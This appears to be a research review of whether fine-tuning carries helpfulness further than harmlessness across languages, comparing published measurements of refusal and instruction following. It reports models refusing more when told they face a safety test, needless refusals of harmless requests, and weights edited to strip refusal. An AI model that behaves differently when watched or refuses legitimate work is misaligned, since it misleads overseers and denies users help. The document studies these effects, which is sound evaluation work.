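# Whether fine-tuning carries helpfulness further than harmlessness across languages, tasks and formats

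## What is compared, and how transfer is measured

A base model is a language model that has only been trained to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behavior they want. They care most about helpfulness and harmlessness. Helpfulness is how well the model understands and carries out legitimate requests, and researchers mostly measure it as instruction following. Harmlessness is how reliably the model avoids giving harmful help, and researchers usually measure it as refusal.

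Most fine-tuning examples are chat in English, but people also write to the assistant in Hausa or Tajik, phrase things oddly, and ask it to operate software. Researchers call this a shift in the input distribution, the kind of inputs a model receives. A common claim is that helpfulness survives such shifts and harmlessness does not, so a model far from its training data can still do what people ask but no longer declines when it should. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a paper from OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues say that alignment has to generalize beyond the tasks and domains of training because people now use these systems in increasingly varied and high-stakes settings.

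### From base model to assistant

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early assistant built on the base model GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the SFT data had about 13,000 prompts.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds judgements to the examples. For InstructGPT the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. From these rankings a second model, the reward model, learned to give any answer a score that is higher the more people would like it. The model that had come out of SFT then wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, and training pushed it towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The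 scores have a definite meaning. If answers A and B score r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))),

so equal scores mean even odds and a lead of one point means 73%.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the language model can serve as its own reward model. The reward in the formula above can be replaced by a constant times the logarithm of a ratio: the probability that the tuned model gives an answer, divided by the probability that the starting model gave it. Training needs only pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is larger when the model ranks the rejected answer above the preferred one. RLHF and DPO are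 both forms of preference tuning.

Fine-tuning uses different data for helpfulness and harmlessness. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two separate datasets at Anthropic. For the first, crowdworkers asked a model for help with text tasks and at each turn picked the more helpful of two answers. For the second, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one, which the reward model then learned to score lower. Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. In DPO, the preference pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness also differ. For *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, the researchers had the model answer harmful prompts several times. Whenever it gave both a refusal and an unsafe answer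 to a prompt, they paired the two, with the refusal as the preferred answer and the unsafe one as the rejected answer.

### Where the claim comes from

The idea that fine-tuning carries helpfulness across languages and tasks goes back to InstructGPT. More than 96% of its fine-tuning data was English, and little of it was code. Yet the model could write a French story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, and it could explain the purpose of a list in a short program. GPT-3 could do such things only with more careful prompting. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that the model had generalized the notion of "following instructions". Their evidence was a handful of examples with hand-picked prompts. They did not measure how often the model succeeded, and they noted that it often replied in English to instructions in other languages.

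InstructGPT provides no matching observation about refusal, because the model had hardly any refusal behavior to transfer. During training, contractors prioritized helpfulness even when a request was potentially harmful, and the researchers wrote that perhaps the model's greatest limitation was that it mostly followed instructions even when that could cause harm.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) introduced the term "mismatched generalization" for cases where safety training fails to generalize to a domain in which the model has capabilities. They attribute it to pretraining data being larger and more varied than safety training data, which leaves some inputs that a model can handle but has never learned to refuse. This explanation could hold even if each refusal example generalized exactly as far as each helpfulness example. Wei and colleagues also name a second cause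 of failed refusals, competing objectives, where the aim of being safe conflicts with the model's other training. A refusal that fails on an unusual input may therefore have failed for a reason unrelated to generalization.

A year later, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) were more cautious in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a survey of open problems. They wrote that fine-tuning, which is done mainly in English, tends to generalize to many other languages but can fail unpredictably, for instance in low-resource languages, those with little text available for training. They cited a controlled study of reward models in which neither accuracy on familiar inputs nor the addition of a few examples of the new kind predicted how well a model would generalize. Their conclusion differs from the claim that helpfulness transfers and harmlessness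 does not, because it allows either behaviour to transfer further in a given case. Each case therefore needs its own measurement.

### The transfer ratio

A simple way to measure is to ask how much of the improvement from fine-tuning reappears on the new inputs:

transfer ratio = (gain on the new input distribution) / (gain on a reference distribution close to the training data).

The gain in helpfulness is the rise in the share of helpful answers. The gain in harmlessness is the fall in the harmful-response rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The following example is invented and uses English as the reference.

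| | English, before and after | Second language, before and after | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers | 20% to 80% | 20% to 65% | 45/60 = 0.75 |
| Harmful-response rate | 80% to 10% | 80% to 40% | 40/70 = 0.57 |

A ratio of 1 means the whole gain carried over to the new inputs, 0 means none of it did, and a negative value means fine-tuning made the behaviour worse on those inputs. In the invented case, both behaviours transferred, and helpfulness transferred more.

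All four columns of numbers are necessary. Suppose a study reported only that the tuned model gives harmful answers to 10% of harmful requests in English and 40% in the second language. That gap is worrying, but helpfulness could have fallen just as steeply, or more so, from English to the second language. Without the figures from before fine-tuning, readers also couldn't tell how much of either behaviour came from the fine-tuning.

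### How the comparison goes wrong

A simple count of harmful answers scores a reply as safe even if the model misread a harmful request and wrote something garbled or off-topic. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that take in sound and images, documents cases in which the model missed the point of the input and a second model, acting as judge, rated the reply "safe". *AfriGuard* (2026), a test of refusals in African languages, calls such replies "incidental non-assistance" and instructs its judge to give them a low safety score.

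*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), a study of models that look up web pages, checked comprehension separately by asking each model to summarize the harmful goal in English and label its intent. Among models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, harm in lower-resource languages stayed about level on requests the model had understood (67.9% to 71.0%) and fell on requests it had not (63.8% to 53.7%). Averaging the two groups of requests together would have made these models look safer in the languages they handled worst.

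Poor comprehension can also hide a gain in harmlessness. If a base model understands half the requests in some language and answers all of those harmfully, its harmful-response rate is 50%. Suppose fine-tuning teaches it to understand every request and refuse half of them, but it still answers the rest harmfully. The rate is still 50% and the transfer ratio for harmlessness is zero, even though the model went from refusing no requests to refusing half. Reporting the model's following rate as well solves this problem. This is the share of requests that get either a relevant answer or a refusal that shows the model understood.

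Ceilings and floors distort the ratio in another way. If a base model already answers 90% of English requests well, fine-tuning can add at most 10 points there, so a rise from 40% to 70% elsewhere yields a ratio of 3 or more. Cutting harmful answers from 10% to 1% counts as only 9 points, while cutting them from 60% to 45% counts as 15, even though the first cut removes 90% of the harmful answers and the second removes 25%. Unequal starting points also distort the ratio. A language that rises from 50% helpful answers to 80%, level with English in the table, gets a ratio of only 0.5. A ratio therefore means little unless the percentages behind it are reported with it.

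Models also differ in their starting points. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found that a preference for harmless over harmful tasks is small or near zero in base models and emerges with later training. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, however, reports that some base models often refused harmful requests after being trained only on harmless mathematics. The two findings concern different measures, so they don't necessarily conflict. But the second means that a refusal in a new language may come partly from pretraining, which included text in that language, so it would be a mistake to credit it entirely to English fine-tuning.

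Finished chat models are harder still to interpret because their makers seldom publish the training data. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) gives this as its reason for using base models in its main analysis. One official chat model in its comparison, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests, and it would be very hard to find out why without the training data.

Where the training data is public, the amounts of helpfulness and harmlessness data differ widely. Bai and colleagues collected 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons in their first round, 52,000 and 2,000 in the second, and 22,000 and none in the third. The recipe of *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of models with openly published training data, is more lopsided. Its three safety datasets supply about 110,000 of roughly 2.15 million SFT prompts, or 5%. Work that reuses the recipe inherits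 the imbalance, as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) did. If refusal then transfers less far than instruction following, the cause may be the nature of refusal or the fact that the model was trained on nearly twenty times as many other prompts.

Equal counts would not settle the question either. Bai and colleagues argue that refusing is easier to learn than being helpful, since a model can score very well on provocative prompts by saying little more than "I can't answer that." Some of their early models learned this too well and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Training on one kind of data also affects the score for the other. In a trial for *Olmo 3*, extra safety data lowered the score on an instruction-following test from 61.7 to 56.0. Extra mathematics data lowered it more, to 54.0, so the loss was not specific to safety data.

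The tests themselves introduce errors. Evaluation is done largely in English, as Anwar and colleagues point out, and researchers often test other languages by machine-translating an English test set. Translations into low-resource languages can be clumsy or wrong. If translation spoils a quarter of the requests in the table's second language, so that they yield neither helpful nor harmful answers, the ratios fall from 0.75 and 0.57 to 0.56 and 0.43, and transfer looks weaker than it is. The two behaviours keep their order only if translation damages both test sets equally, but a request whose harm lies in one technical word may be easier to spoil than a request for a poem.

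Another language model then usually grades the answers. Anwar and colleagues note that such judges are known to favour long answers, answers in a certain position, and answers they generated themselves. Helpful answers tend to be long and refusals short, so a preference for long answers may affect the helpfulness and harmlessness scores differently. A judge may also be weak in the language being tested. Clear instructions reduce some of these problems. Under the instructions for *AfriGuard*, poor grammar alone does not make an answer less safe, and a refusal followed by harmful help is still unsafe.

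A model that refuses everything has a harmful-response rate of zero, so refusals of harmless requests can pass for safety when a test contains only harmful ones. To account for this, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measure refusal selectivity, which is the percentage of harmful requests refused minus the percentage of harmless requests refused. A model that refuses everything therefore scores zero. In their tests on low-resource languages, one method for strengthening refusals reached only 6.8 points because it also refused so many harmless requests. Training data can also cause needless refusals. *How I Aligned Your Model* added short harmless requests to its safety examples because almost every short task in that data would otherwise have come with a refusal, and a model could have learned to refuse any short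 request.

### A design that would settle it

A clean test would train three copies of one base model: one on helpfulness data, one on harmlessness data and one on both. The untouched base model would provide the baseline. The two kinds of data would match in number of examples, language and prompt length. Because refusing may be easier to learn, a second comparison should match the copies by how much they have improved in English. The helpfulness data would have to be free of refusals. One way to do this is to remove every reply that opens with a refusal, as *How I Aligned Your Model* did with its general instruction data.

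Experiments also need to control for the order of training. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes models trained to refuse both questions beyond their knowledge and harmful requests. Models that learned safety refusals first ended with high rates of safety refusal but much reduced general ability, while those that learned knowledge refusals first kept their general ability and still refused as intended. An experimenter who tried only one order could mistake an effect of that order for a fact about generalization.

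Every copy would then be tested on the same shifts in language, wording and task for both behaviours. Native speakers would write or at least check the requests, and each harmful request would have a harmless partner on the same subject. The scores would be the instruction-following rate, the harmful-response rate and the rate of needless refusals, each measured before and after fine-tuning. The results would support the claim if harmlessness had a lower transfer ratio than helpfulness on requests the model understood, across several shifts and more than one base model. This design isolates how the two behaviours generalize. Someone who only wants to know whether a particular chat model is safe in Hausa can skip the matching and test that model in Hausa for both behaviours.

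## Both behaviours measured in the same models across languages

Most tests of chat models in other languages count only refusals of harmful requests. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) also counted how often a model followed the request at all, before and after fine-tuning. Their figures therefore give a transfer ratio for each behaviour in the same model. In Meta's official chat model, harmlessness transferred further across languages than helpfulness, contrary to the usual claim.

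### Llama 2 before and after fine-tuning

Shen and colleagues worked with Llama 2 7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2023. They took a set of harmful requests in English and translated them by machine into four more high-resource languages (Simplified Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu). The same translator turned the model's answers back into English, and GPT-4 sorted them. An answer was irrelevant if it was nonsense or missed the request, harmful if it engaged with the request and had harmful content, and harmless if it recognized the malicious intent and refused. Two scores follow from the counts:

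harmful rate = harmful / (harmful + harmless)

following rate = 1 − irrelevant / all answers

The first formula leaves out irrelevant answers, so a model that babbles in Igbo gets no credit for safety.

The table compares the base model with Llama 2 chat, Meta's official assistant, which Meta trained with RLHF.

| | High-resource, base to chat | Low-resource, base to chat | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
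| Harmful rate | 77.4% to 35.6% | 80.4% to 57.0% | 23.4/41.8 = 0.56 |
| Following rate | 33.0% to 90.8% | 24.8% to 36.8% | 12.0/57.8 = 0.21 |

The gain in harmlessness in low-resource languages was more than half the gain in high-resource languages, but for following it was only a fifth. The paper reports that the harmful rate fell by 44.8 points in high-resource languages, but its before-and-after figures give 41.8. The other two high-resource reductions in the same table are also 3.0 points too large, as if someone had subtracted from the low-resource starting value of 80.4. Using the printed 44.8 would make the harmlessness ratio 0.52, which is still higher than the ratio for following.

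### What the following rate counted

A more serious problem is that Shen and colleagues scored following only on harmful requests, not on ordinary ones such as asking for a recipe or a summary in Hausa. Refusing a harmful request counts as following, so a model that learns to refuse improves on both scores.

Multiplying each language's harmful rate by its following rate gives the share of all answers that were harmful, and the remaining followed requests were refusals. In the high-resource languages, refusals rose from 8% of all answers to 58%. Following improved by 58 points in these languages, and about 51 of those points were new refusals. In the low-resource languages, refusals rose from 5% to 16%. Refusal as a share of all requests therefore has a transfer ratio of 0.22, nearly the same as the 0.21 for following.

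The experiment supports a fairly narrow conclusion. The chat model's ability to understand requests carried over badly to the low-resource languages. Where it did understand a request, about half of the shift towards refusing carried over too. This is still some evidence against the claim that helpfulness carries over while harmlessness does not, but the experiment didn't measure help with legitimate requests. The two harmful rates also cover different sets of requests, since the base model understood a quarter of the low-resource requests and the chat model a little over a third.

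Harmful answers rose from 25% to 32% of all answers in the high-resource languages, because the chat model understood many more requests.

Meta did not disclose which languages its safety data covered. If the data included Spanish or Chinese, some of the gain in high-resource languages came from direct training. The ratios would then measure how evenly the whole training process worked across languages and give little evidence of how far the effects of English training spread. The model is also old, and its chat version still gave harmful answers to 30% of the English requests it followed.

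### Fine-tuning on English, on Kamba and on ten languages

Shen and colleagues trained their own models on HH-RLHF, the public release of the Anthropic comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected, translated into all ten languages. They describe their training examples as covering only safety and ethics, which suggests they left out the helpfulness half, and they give this as the reason instruction following hardly improved. SFT on all ten languages cut the harmful rate by 20.0 points in the high-resource group and 9.8 in the low-resource group. RLHF on top of that undid much of the gain, and the harmful rate in the low-resource group rose back to 78.0%. The reason is the reward model, which picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but 49.4% in low-resource ones, which is about chance.

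These runs included every tested language in training, so they can't show transfer to a new language. Shen and colleagues also trained on English alone, which can show transfer to the other languages. The table gives gains in percentage points, averaged over the languages in each group; a negative number means the behaviour got worse.

| English-only training | English | Four other high-resource languages | Five low-resource languages |
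|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, fall in harmful rate | 43 | 4.0 | −1.2 |
| SFT, rise in following rate | 19 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| RLHF, fall in harmful rate | 26 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| RLHF, rise in following rate | 13 | 10.3 | 1.0 |

After English RLHF, instruction following transferred to the other high-resource languages with a ratio of 0.79 and harmlessness with a ratio of 0.19. This result, from the same paper, matches the usual claim that helpfulness carries further. After English SFT, neither behaviour transferred much (−0.04 and 0.09), and in the low-resource languages every ratio is close to zero. Which behaviour transfers further therefore depends on the training method and the languages, even with the same base model and test requests. A 13-point gain in English is also a weak basis for a ratio.

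Training on Kamba, a language of Kenya, did not lower the harmful rate even in Kamba, where it was 74% in the base model, 75% after SFT and 78% after RLHF.

### Scarce pretraining text as an explanation

Shen and colleagues attribute the gap in harmlessness to pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the harmful rate was almost the same in both groups of languages, so the gap opened during fine-tuning. It opened even when every language had the same amount of fine-tuning data, so they rule out uneven data as the cause. Fine-tuning on data in a low-resource language also didn't help that language. They conclude that the model was pretrained on too little text in these languages to learn much from fine-tuning in them.

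They tested this with ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on translation data in many languages, and gave it the same ten-language SFT. In the low-resource languages, the harmful rate was 68.2%, compared with 70.6% without the extra pretraining, and the following rate was 29.8%, compared with 28.2%. They read this as support. But the harmful rate in the high-resource languages also fell by 2.4 points, from 57.4% to 55.0%, so the gap between the groups stayed at 13.2 points. The gap in following widened slightly, from 9.6 to 10.2 points. Because the extra pretraining helped both groups about equally, these results are only weak evidence that the low-resource languages lacked pretraining data.

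Bad translation could produce much the same results. The Kamba training data came from a machine translator, and if many of the examples were garbled, the model would learn less from them than from the same number of clean ones. Shen and colleagues acknowledge translation noise in their tests, and their training data had the same weakness. The pretraining explanation may well be right, since a model can't refuse a request it doesn't understand, but this experiment doesn't establish it. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, a 2026 position paper that reviews 207 studies, nonetheless treats the pretraining bottleneck as demonstrated. It cites reward models that score 49–50% in low-resource languages, the same range that Shen and colleagues reported.

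### Newer chat models

Refusal still drops steeply in low-resource languages in models one generation newer. Aziz and colleagues tested three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones, among them Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba. Refusal fell far less in Gemma-2-9B (94.5% to 70.3%) than in Qwen2.5-7B (85.6% to 28.8%). *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) found an even wider gap for Llama-3.1-8B, which refused all 100 requests in English and 7 of them in Somali.

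In the low-resource languages, Aziz and colleagues' models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests. This looks like a clear case of the usual claim that models keep answering but refuse less often. It doesn't prove that claim, because a reply that isn't a refusal may not be useful, and there are no figures from before fine-tuning.

### Safety gain and safety cost

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four chat models that are strong in many languages with copies of the same models that barely refuse. The copies' makers had removed the refusal direction from the weights, which is the direction in a model's internal activations along which harmful requests that it refuses differ from harmless ones. Yoon and colleagues call the originals "aligned" and the copies "unaligned". They chose these copies over base models because base models follow instructions too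 poorly for their answers to be worth comparing. The comparison therefore isolates what refusal training adds and takes away, but doesn't measure how far instruction following itself had spread.

They defined two measures for each language:

safety gain = unsafe rate of the unaligned model − unsafe rate of the aligned model

safety cost = share of comparisons in which the unaligned model's answer is the more helpful one

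The test of the gain used harmful requests. The test of the drawback used harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), and GPT-5-mini judged the pairs of answers. The languages were English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. In the table, the second number in each cell is the average over the five non-English languages, and the last column shows the aligned model's refusals on the hardest set of harmless requests.

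| Model | Safety gain, points | Safety cost, % | Needless refusals, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22.5 / 20.1 | 50.1 / 50.7 | 10 / 12 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.4 / 59.2 | 28.4 / 39.4 | 12 / 23 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.4 / 77.2 | 17.5 / 36.8 | 22 / 42 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.1 / 69.5 | 57.4 / 47.1 | 17 / 14 |

(Qwen3's refusals come from its reasoning mode and its safety costs from the mode without reasoning.)

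The safety gain outside English was between 89% and 100% of the gain in English. Much of this may come from direct training in these languages, since they all have more text available than Kamba, and the makers of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 stress the models' multilingual support and safety training. Still, large recent models show hardly any shortfall in protection in well-supported languages.

The treatment of harmless requests did differ. Gemma 3 refused 53 of 100 of the hardest ones in Vietnamese and 22 in English. It also gave unsafe answers to slightly more harmful requests in Vietnamese (8.3%) than in English (5.4%). Yoon and colleagues call this combination of weaker protection and more refusals of harmless requests a "double penalty" and say it affects most of the non-English languages. Their own figures show it in nine of the twenty pairings of a model with a non-English language, and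 in several of those the safety gain is only a point or two smaller than in English. The evidence for extra refusals of harmless requests in Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 is much stronger than the evidence for weaker protection.

The name "safety cost" can also mislead, because a score of 50% means the two versions are about equally helpful. Gemma's 17.5% in English therefore means the judge mostly preferred the aligned model. It still did in other languages, but less often. Part of that preference may reflect damage to the unaligned copy, which averaged 62.2 on a general multilingual test, against 66.0 for the original. The damage was similar across languages, so it can't easily explain a gap between them.

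Yoon and colleagues also tested whether answer length or dangerous-sounding requests could explain the gap from English. When they compared only answers of similar length, the average gap shrank from 19.3 points to 13.3 for Gemma and from 10.9 to 8.0 for Qwen2.5. On ordinary requests that didn't sound dangerous, it was 6.2 points for Gemma and −0.1 for Qwen2.5. The gap therefore arises mostly on requests near the boundary of what the models refuse. Outright refusals explain most of it on the hardest requests. On the two easier sets, refusal rates hardly differed, and when the unaligned answers won, it was mainly because they were more practical or more complete.

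In Qwen3, by contrast, the safety cost is highest in English, and a small training experiment reproduced this. Yoon and colleagues trained two models from the Qwen3-8B base on the same 60,000 instructions, spread evenly over the six languages. One model also got 20,000 more instructions of the same kind, and the other got 20,000 English safety examples. The safety cost was 57.9% in English and between 39.5% and 43.8% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. The Korean output was too broken to judge. The English safety data made the model less helpful on borderline requests in English but not in the other four languages. This would be consistent with caution staying in the language of its training data, but they report no rates of unsafe responses that could confirm it.

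### Needless refusals from language to language

Needless refusals don't rise steadily as a language's resources shrink, as they should if scarce training text caused them. On Yoon and colleagues' hardest requests, Llama-3.3 refused 33% of them in French, which has plenty of text, and 7% in Thai, which has much less. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examined models asked to rewrite hateful sentences without the hate, a legitimate task that involves offensive words. Needless refusals were much more common in Spanish and consistently rare in Chinese, and sentence length didn't explain the difference.

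*TukaBench* (2026) gave models harmless requests in English and six African languages. The models often refused close to half of the requests, with no clear difference between English and the other languages. But their answers were more often off-target or incoherent in the African languages than in English. Measuring only refusals would have missed this loss of helpfulness.

The kind of request affects refusal at least as much as the language does. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o declined 2.0% of the questions in Zulu, 1.5% in Swahili and none in English. The newer GPT-5.4 declined 0.06% across all languages, and Gemini-3-Flash declined none. For plain questions like these, rates of outright refusal now barely differ between languages.

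Refusal rates also change when a model is told it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada, with and without a note that the conversation was a scored safety test. The note raised refusals of harmful requests by 14.4 points in the Indian languages and 10.6 in English, which closed the gap between them. It also raised needless refusals from 6.9% to 11.3% in the Indian languages, but by only 1.1 points in English. When a model recognizes a safety test, the results can therefore hide a gap in harmlessness between languages and exaggerate a gap in needless refusals.

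### Ten languages with human judges

Nearly all these numbers come from a language model acting as judge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) compared such a judge with people who know the languages. Government AI safety institutes and similar bodies, led by Singapore's, tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in English, French, Mandarin, Cantonese, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The report appeared in January 2026, but the tests ended by February 2025. Human annotators marked an answer acceptable if it was both safe and relevant.

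On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Scores in the other languages were within roughly 10 to 15 points of English. Scores were lowest on prompts written to override a model's instructions, where at least one model fell to about 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, English scored below the best of the other languages, by 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. Because "acceptable" combines safety with relevance, these figures don't measure helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and a transfer ratio can't be calculated without results for the base models.

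The institutes' closer look at refusals is more useful here. In every language, the models usually gave reasons or suggested a legal alternative when they refused. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi they tended to avoid a direct no, which the annotators attributed to politeness. In Farsi a refusal often began with an explanation, or consisted only of advice on something lawful, and the supporting advice was poorer than in English. One model was more cautious about intellectual property in Farsi than in English and often refused harmless questions on it. In several languages, models made the opposite mistake of giving a warning and then part of the harmful help. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English.

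These habits caused the automatic judge to mislabel answers. It missed Farsi refusals unless they came at the start of the answer, and in many languages it accepted harmful answers because they opened with a warning. Its labels differed from the annotators' in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and in more than 5% in six of the ten languages.

For Japanese, the institutes published the full counts on 400 prompts. The judge marked 41 of one model's answers as unacceptable, while the annotators marked 81. For the other model, the counts were 11 and 30. The judge also missed 85 of the first model's 152 refusals. On safety, it never rejected an answer that the annotators accepted. In Kiswahili, it marked some safe answers as unsafe and counted more refusals than the annotators did. The annotators for Japanese could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, so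 the true disagreement may be larger. Replacing the judge with people raised the first model's rate of unacceptable answers in Japanese from 10% to 20%. That shift is many times larger than most of the differences in safety gain between languages that Yoon and colleagues measured with an automatic judge.

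## Training for helpfulness in one language and its effects in others

Shen and colleagues trained on safety examples and scored only responses to harmful requests, so their experiment couldn't show how far help with ordinary requests spreads. In other experiments, researchers trained models on ordinary instructions in one language, usually English, and tested them in several others. Helpfulness spread to the other languages, and in some models a greater readiness to answer harmful requests spread too.

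### English instructions tested in French, Portuguese and Russian

In *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2, a model pretrained mainly on English, on English instructions alone. They used two datasets, one with 15,000 examples and the other with 1,000 carefully chosen ones. Fluent speakers scored the answers to 30 instructions in each language from 0 to 2. The table gives the 13-billion-parameter model's scores in English and its average scores across French, Portuguese and Russian.

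| Score out of 2 | 15,000 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.77 / 1.35 | 1.60 / 0.94 |
| Answer in the right language | 2.00 / 1.87 | 2.00 / 1.27 |
| Fluency | 2.00 / 1.81 | 1.97 / 1.25 |
| Factual accuracy | 1.80 / 1.46 | 1.83 / 1.16 |
| Logical coherence | 2.00 / 1.86 | 1.93 / 1.47 |

With the larger dataset, the model nearly always answered in the right language, and its answers were mostly fluent and coherent. Their factual accuracy was weaker. The model could explain the rules of popular American games in English but often made them up in the other languages. Using a base model with extra pretraining in ten languages did not improve accuracy, and neither did adding machine-translated instructions to the training data. That makes sense if a model gets most of its facts from pretraining and learns from fine-tuning mainly how to answer.

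The transfer depended on how the researchers trained the model. A thousand examples were nearly enough for English but far too few for the other languages. Helpfulness outside English also fell to 1.14 when they used LoRA, a method that takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights, and to 1.19 with a 7-billion-parameter model. When the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was ten times the best value, the model mixed languages and overfitted to English. At a tenth of the best value, some answers were less relevant.

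Chirkova and Nikoulina also added conditions to the instructions, such as a list of a certain length or a scientific style. The model met 65% of these conditions in Russian and 62% in English, so this part of instruction following carried over almost completely. They report no scores for the base model, so a transfer ratio cannot be calculated. The model scored 1.98 for harmlessness outside English, but on ordinary instructions that gave it little to refuse.

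Training in languages other than English also transfers. *Deep Exploration of Cross-Lingual Zero-Shot Generalization in Instruction Tuning* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned a multilingual model on either 51 Korean datasets or 62 English ones, then tested it in the other language on kinds of task left out of training. Korean training raised English scores by an average of 20.7% over the baseline, and English training raised Korean scores by 13.6%. On several tasks, the model did nearly as well as when it was trained in the test language. The tasks were mostly short ones, such as classifying the sentiment of a review, so the results are weaker evidence about open-ended chat.

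### Preference tuning and what a win rate shows

Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, applied preference tuning to Aya 23 8B, a chat model already pretrained and supervised fine-tuned in 23 languages. They used 50,000 prompts, either all in English, which left 22 languages without preference tuning, or spread evenly over English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese, which left 18.

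They compared DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, with RLOO, a form of RLHF. RLOO is an "online" method, meaning that the model writes new answers during training, in this case two for each prompt.

GPT-4 Turbo compared each tuned model's answers with those of the original Aya 23 on 200 instructions per language. The outcome measure was the win rate, the share of instructions on which it preferred the tuned model's answer. Because it could also declare a tie, a win rate below 50% can still mean improvement, so the useful figure is the margin, the win rate minus the loss rate.

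| Training | English: win, loss, margin | Languages left out: win, loss, margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, English only | 52.0, 33.5, 18.5 | 42.9, 40.9, 2.0 |
| RLOO, English only | 47.5, 38.5, 9.0 | 46.3, 39.3, 7.3 |
| DPO, five languages | 50.5, 28.5, 22.0 | 43.3, 39.5, 3.8 |
| RLOO, five languages | 55.5, 30.5, 25.0 | 54.9, 35.5, 19.4 |

(The second margin of 7.3 is as printed; the win and loss rates beside it differ by 7.0.)

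If the margin counts as the gain, English-only training had a transfer ratio of 0.11 with DPO and 0.81 with RLOO. The RLOO ratio is very uncertain because the English margin of 9.0 points, measured on 200 instructions, has a standard error of about 6.5 points and could easily be chance. The ratio is also high partly because RLOO improved English less than DPO did. The results of training on five languages are firmer. RLOO's margin was 19.4 points in the 18 languages left out, and the averages that Dang and colleagues report for all 23 languages imply about 13 points in the four non-English languages in the training data. Under DPO, both margins were about 4 points. Languages included in preference tuning therefore had no clear advantage over those left out. Training on several languages seems to have mattered more than which ones were included, at least for RLOO.

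A win rate only shows that a judge prefers the new answers to another model's, not how good they are. A model whose Turkish goes from poor to slightly less poor can win by the same margin as one whose English goes from good to excellent. For example, in *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning on answers the model wrote itself, the tuned version of EuroLLM-9B beat the original in Galician, Welsh, Maltese and Irish, but it narrowed the gap to a larger Gemma model only in Galician and Maltese.

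Judges' preference for long answers can also distort scores. GPT-3.5 gave the non-English answers of Chirkova and Nikoulina's model trained on 1,000 examples 1.52 for helpfulness, while people gave them 0.94. Chirkova and Nikoulina attribute the difference to that model's much longer answers. A general win rate also doesn't separate helpfulness from harmlessness, and Dang and colleagues don't report how their tuning affected refusals.

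English DPO transferred well to other languages with a different base model. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) started from a version of Llama 3 8B that had been fine-tuned only in English, and measured its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo before and after English DPO. The length-corrected win rate rose from 9.0% to 17.2% in English and from 4.7% to 11.0% on average in Spanish, Russian, German and French, a transfer ratio of 0.77. Aya 23 may have had less to gain from English DPO because it had already had SFT in every test language.

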